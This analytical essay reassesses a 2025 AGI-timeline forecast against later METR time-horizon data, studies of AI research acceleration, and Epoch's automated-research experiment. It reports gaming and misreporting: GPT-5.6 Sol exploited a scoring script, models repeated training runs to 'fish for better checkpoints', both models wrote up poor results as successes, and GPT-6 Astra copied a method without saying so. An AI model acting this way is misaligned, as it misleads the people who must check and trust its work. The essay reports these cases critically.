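The reader who suspected an overreaction also argued that OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors, rather than the most capable one it could build. This argument has some force, because Epoch later estimated that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, whereas Greenblatt's post counts GPT-5 among the training runs "much bigger than GPT-4". If Epoch is right, GPT-5 was a weak test of whether larger runs would produce a jump. But Greenblatt's view rested on the whole year, in which Anthropic's and xAI's models had not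 produced a jump either.

Several readers objected to relying so heavily on METR. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, said that time horizons were the best data available for extrapolation but were still only one data set, which might not mean what people think. Another said that METR's tasks and SWE-bench cover a narrow part of software engineering and that AI's real-world effect is much smaller. Kwa's caveats support these objections. For example, time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

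These are good reasons to distrust the dates, but they do little to support short timelines. If METR's tasks overstate AI's abilities, full automation is further away than the extrapolation suggests, and Greenblatt should have lengthened his timelines more. He included the two-year gap after month-long tasks partly to account for this. The objection would favor shorter timelines only if AI were improving at research in ways METR's tasks don't measure.

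Another commenter doubted that month-long horizons were necessary, arguing that less capable AI might already speed up research enormously with good tools and many small experiments running in parallel. Greenblatt took up a similar argument in September. He guessed that AI able to complete eight-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company with 50% reliability would make engineers about twice as productive. That would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of at most 1.2, because progress also depends on compute and other kinds of research work. He gave a 15% chance that such AI would more than double the overall pace.

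The most direct objection to the size of the update is that the jump might just be late. In July, Kokotajlo had drawn a comparison with chatbots. In 2020 one could have expected companies to turn language models into popular chatbots before long, and by mid-2022 some well-informed people took the lack of them as a sign that the technology had hit a wall. Companies succeeded a few months later. RL might be in a similar position if companies had increased the compute but were still training on poor environments.

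In the example above, the size of Ana's update depends on how likely a future with a jump is to look ordinary through August 2025. If that chance is 30% rather than 10%, her probability for 2029 falls only to 22%.

Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thought that better environments would matter a great deal, but that they had already driven much of the progress since late 2024, so the trend already accounted for them. A long, straight trend is made up of many advances that each seem big enough to break it to the people working on them. Without a steady supply of them, growth would slow down.

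This argument works well for ordinary improvements but cannot rule out extraordinary ones. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in the past 20 years that broke the trend: deep learning at scale, beginning in 2012 with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and generative pretraining, beginning with GPT-1. One per decade would imply about a 30% chance of another before 2029. He did not think a breakthrough would necessarily be enough for full automation, but the possibility was partly why he didn't go lower than 15%. At the start of the year he had put more weight on RL producing a jump, and he later concluded that he had been "too bullish ex-ante".

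## How the disputed points look after later evidence

### The pace since GPT-5

For about three months after GPT-5's release, METR's measurements seemed to support the critics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 122 minutes, slightly below GPT-5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on November 19, reached 162 minutes, only 25 more than GPT-5. METR called this an on-trend improvement because it fell between the values that the trends with seven-month and four-month doubling times gave for that date. But METR had fitted those trends to many models. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone implies a doubling time of about 430 days.

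Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the apparent slowdown was gone.

Greenblatt had expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days in the two years after GPT-5. The table projects GPT-5's result forward at that rate and compares the forecasts with METR's estimates. The starting value is 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged one. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the last two forecasts are ranges based on a starting value between 2 hours 51 minutes and 3 hours 34 minutes.

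| Model | Days after GPT-5 | Task suite | 170-day forecast | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 | original | 3 h 29 min | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | original | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | enlarged | 5 h 34 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 | enlarged, corrected | 6 to 7.5 h | about 12 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 323 (to METR's evaluation) | enlarged, corrected | 10.6 to 13.3 h | 11.3 h |

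Claude Opus 4.5 was well above the forecast on the original suite and slightly below it on the enlarged one. Nearly all of the difference comes from GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55% with the new tasks, while that of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. Over the longer period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November, the time horizon doubled about every 115 days on either suite. In August, Greenblatt had estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 and expected slower growth to follow, but growth through November was faster than his estimate.

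Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the clearest departure from his forecast. Its 12-hour time horizon implies a doubling time of 88 to 104 days since GPT-5, shorter even than the four-month trend. However, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 170-day forecast. The interval does rule out a stall after o3, which GPT-5's result alone could not, because its lower end is well above 3 hours 21 minutes, the top of o3's interval on the enlarged suite.

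The speed of progress surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend of just under 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that seven weeks later, in early March, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours with ten months still to go.

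In November 2025, METR estimated how long a time horizon OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026 if past trends held. It took the 97.5th percentile, 13 hours 25 minutes, as a worst case. Opus 4.6 nearly reached that two months early. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model and METR measured it on the enlarged suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons.

METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Counting every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure gives 11.3 hours, which would suggest a return to Greenblatt's pace. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). This difference is at least 24-fold, whereas the same choice changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about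 40%. For Sol, the scoring rule is therefore a larger source of uncertainty than the tasks themselves. The 270 hours should not be taken literally, because a model that exploits the scoring script has not done the work, and the figure is far beyond anything the suite can measure.

Sol was also not necessarily the most capable model of its time. On May 8, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At a doubling time of 170 days, the best models would have reached 16 hours only between August and October 2026. METR already needed the warning in May, which is another sign that 170 days was too long, but nobody can say by how much because measurements in that range are unreliable.

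### Whether growth accelerated

The dispute over superexponential growth started with GPT-5's 80% time horizon, which tdo (2025) gave as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum. A commenter, β-redex, replied that this seemed strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose superexponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Reaching that from 25 minutes would have required a doubling every 45 days. β-redex did not expect any model to improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, added that scores on the programming test SWE-bench were at 75% and had to reach 85% by the end of the month to match the scenario.

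β-redex was right about the end of 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, with an interval of 9 to 80 minutes, so even the top of the interval was a third of what was needed to match the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better by this measure. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* discusses the Opus 4.5 result, and commenters there were puzzled that the 80% horizon had stayed flat while the 50% horizon climbed. One pointed out that the model was more accurate on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. METR's fitted accuracy curve cannot represent this pattern because it can only fall as tasks get longer.

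That is a reason not to read much into the flat 80% horizon. The fitting mistake METR found the following March had also made every curve too shallow, which tends to shorten the 80% horizon. So the evidence counts against the curve in *AI 2027*, which was far too steep for 2025, but it does little to confirm or rule out milder superexponential growth, such as Kokotajlo's example in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

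The 50% horizons at first seem to favor acceleration. Using the enlarged task suite, and older estimates for the earliest models, METR calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

A single increase in the growth rate would also produce this pattern. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged suite's results, describes growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It attributes the faster rate to the expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable part of the compute budget and can no longer grow so much faster than everything else. On this account the faster growth is temporary, whereas under superexponential growth the rate would keep rising.

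METR's suite stopped measuring time horizons reliably at about the point where the two accounts begin to differ. If GPT-5's time horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes and then doubled every 89 days, it would pass 16 hours in mid-February 2026. If the first doubling took 89 days and each later one took 10% less time, the horizon would be about 18 hours on the same date. An estimate with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours cannot distinguish 16 hours from 18. By late June, the two horizons would be about 44 and 69 hours. A suitable test might detect that difference, but both values are far above the limit of METR's suite.

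The enlarged suite included 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and researchers estimated the length of the others. If those estimates tend to be too high, steady growth will look like acceleration as models reach the longest tasks. Estimates that tend to be too low will hide real acceleration.

In November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks much longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This rules out a plateau on checkable tasks, but it does not settle whether the growth rate is increasing.

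Better evidence for acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase in speed. The assessment measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, rather than with the time horizon.

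Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration is clear only with unreleased models included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Even so, an interval that starts at 1.3 makes an unchanged pace at Anthropic unlikely.

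METR found research itself getting faster. Kokotajlo had predicted acceleration for a different reason, that longer tasks require fewer new skills, and his argument would hold even if research went on at a constant speed. Either cause, or both together, can make a time horizon grow superexponentially.

### From test tasks to research

A longer time horizon brings full automation closer only if success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. In August 2025, METR found that agents' code often passed automated tests but was rarely usable as written. METR gave other examples in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In a study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers got little or no benefit from AI tools, although the models of the time had time horizons of about an hour.

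OpenAI has since estimated, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that agents in its own laboratory completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex programming of the systems that run finished models.

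METR's curve gives a rough time horizon for each of these percentages. If the typical task takes 2 hours 50 minutes and the slope is 0.83, the value METR's results imply for GPT-5, then a 23% success rate corresponds to a 50% time horizon of about 40 minutes, and 46% to about 2 hours 20 minutes. That is 1.8 doublings between March and October, or one every four months.

On OpenAI's research tasks, time horizons grew at a pace similar to the faster of METR's two trends, but they were much shorter than on METR's tasks. The estimate of 2 hours 20 minutes for OpenAI's agents in October 2026 falls between the horizons of o3 and GPT-5 on METR's enlarged suite. This suggests that the agents were about as good at real research tasks as the models of spring and summer 2025 had been at METR's tasks.

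The true gap is probably somewhat smaller. METR times contractors who are new to a problem, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes a researcher three hours might take a contractor a day. But researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they presumably hold back some they expect it to fail.

Technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) and finds a much larger gap. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario's is more than 100 times longer. Naam also calculates that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But his source inferred the METR horizon from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring it,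 and 80% horizons are METR's least reliable output. The factor of 33 is therefore unreliable, but the direction of the finding is believable, since agents that succeed at 79% of one kind of work and 25% of another will rarely be reliable on a mixture.

All of this concerns separate tasks that a researcher has already defined. Epoch AI tested something closer to research as a whole (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new post-training method. Epoch compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

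Neither model's method came close to the human one. Sol's produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% at equal running time, because it slowed training. Most of that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both then presented their results as successes in their write-ups.

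Newer models that had probably learned the human method in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an unacknowledged partial copy of that method. Owen and Bye conclude that models are held back by carrying out ideas as well as by having them. They also say that recent models score far better than models of a year ago would have. The test covered only one invention, which is a small sample, and a different one might have suited the models better. The misleading write-ups matter whatever the score, because somebody has to check such work line by line.

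METR's new tests are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own office and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

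Marcus and Newport could fairly claim some of this as support, since the weak results are mostly in work that a script can't check. But AI seems to be speeding up research anyway, which counts against their reading. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times between two models from the same year, on a task with a single number to improve.

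METR's finding at Anthropic suggests a large effect beyond such tasks. If the pace of progress there has doubled and AI accounts for most of the increase, AI has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. The commenter who had told Greenblatt to expect an enormous speedup before month-long horizons was right that a speedup would come first, but overstated its size if the factor is 1.5 or 2.

### Timelines in 2026

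Greenblatt later raised his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 to a bit below 30%, more than reversing the cut he had made after GPT-5. He was responding to new evidence that AI could often complete very large software tasks when the results were easy to check.

Greenblatt's reasoning in August 2025 was sound given what he knew. He had lowered the figure because the jump to an eight-hour time horizon that he described for Redwood Research had not happened. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, on the enlarged task suite. Kokotajlo's suggestion that the jump might just be late now looks more plausible, and Greenblatt probably underestimated the chance of a delay.

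He also underestimated how much AI would help with research. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected it to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. A year before that forecast, he had guessed a speedup of at most 1.2 times even from agents that could succeed half the time on eight-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents appear well short of that level. Yet METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies a speedup of 1.5 times or more, and Anthropic had given the same figure six weeks earlier in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5.

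Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI back to around the end of 2029 before the strongest of this evidence arrived. *AI 2027* now has a mixed record. Its curve for the 80% time horizon was much too steep, but Mowshowitz calculates that research at Anthropic is speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that research there will be led mainly by Claude in mid-2027 and nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

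Epoch's experiment is the best reason to doubt such an early date. Greenblatt's estimate allowed for weaknesses like those Epoch found by putting two years between month-long test tasks and automated research engineering. But if AI continues to make research twice as fast, two years of work at the old speed would take one.
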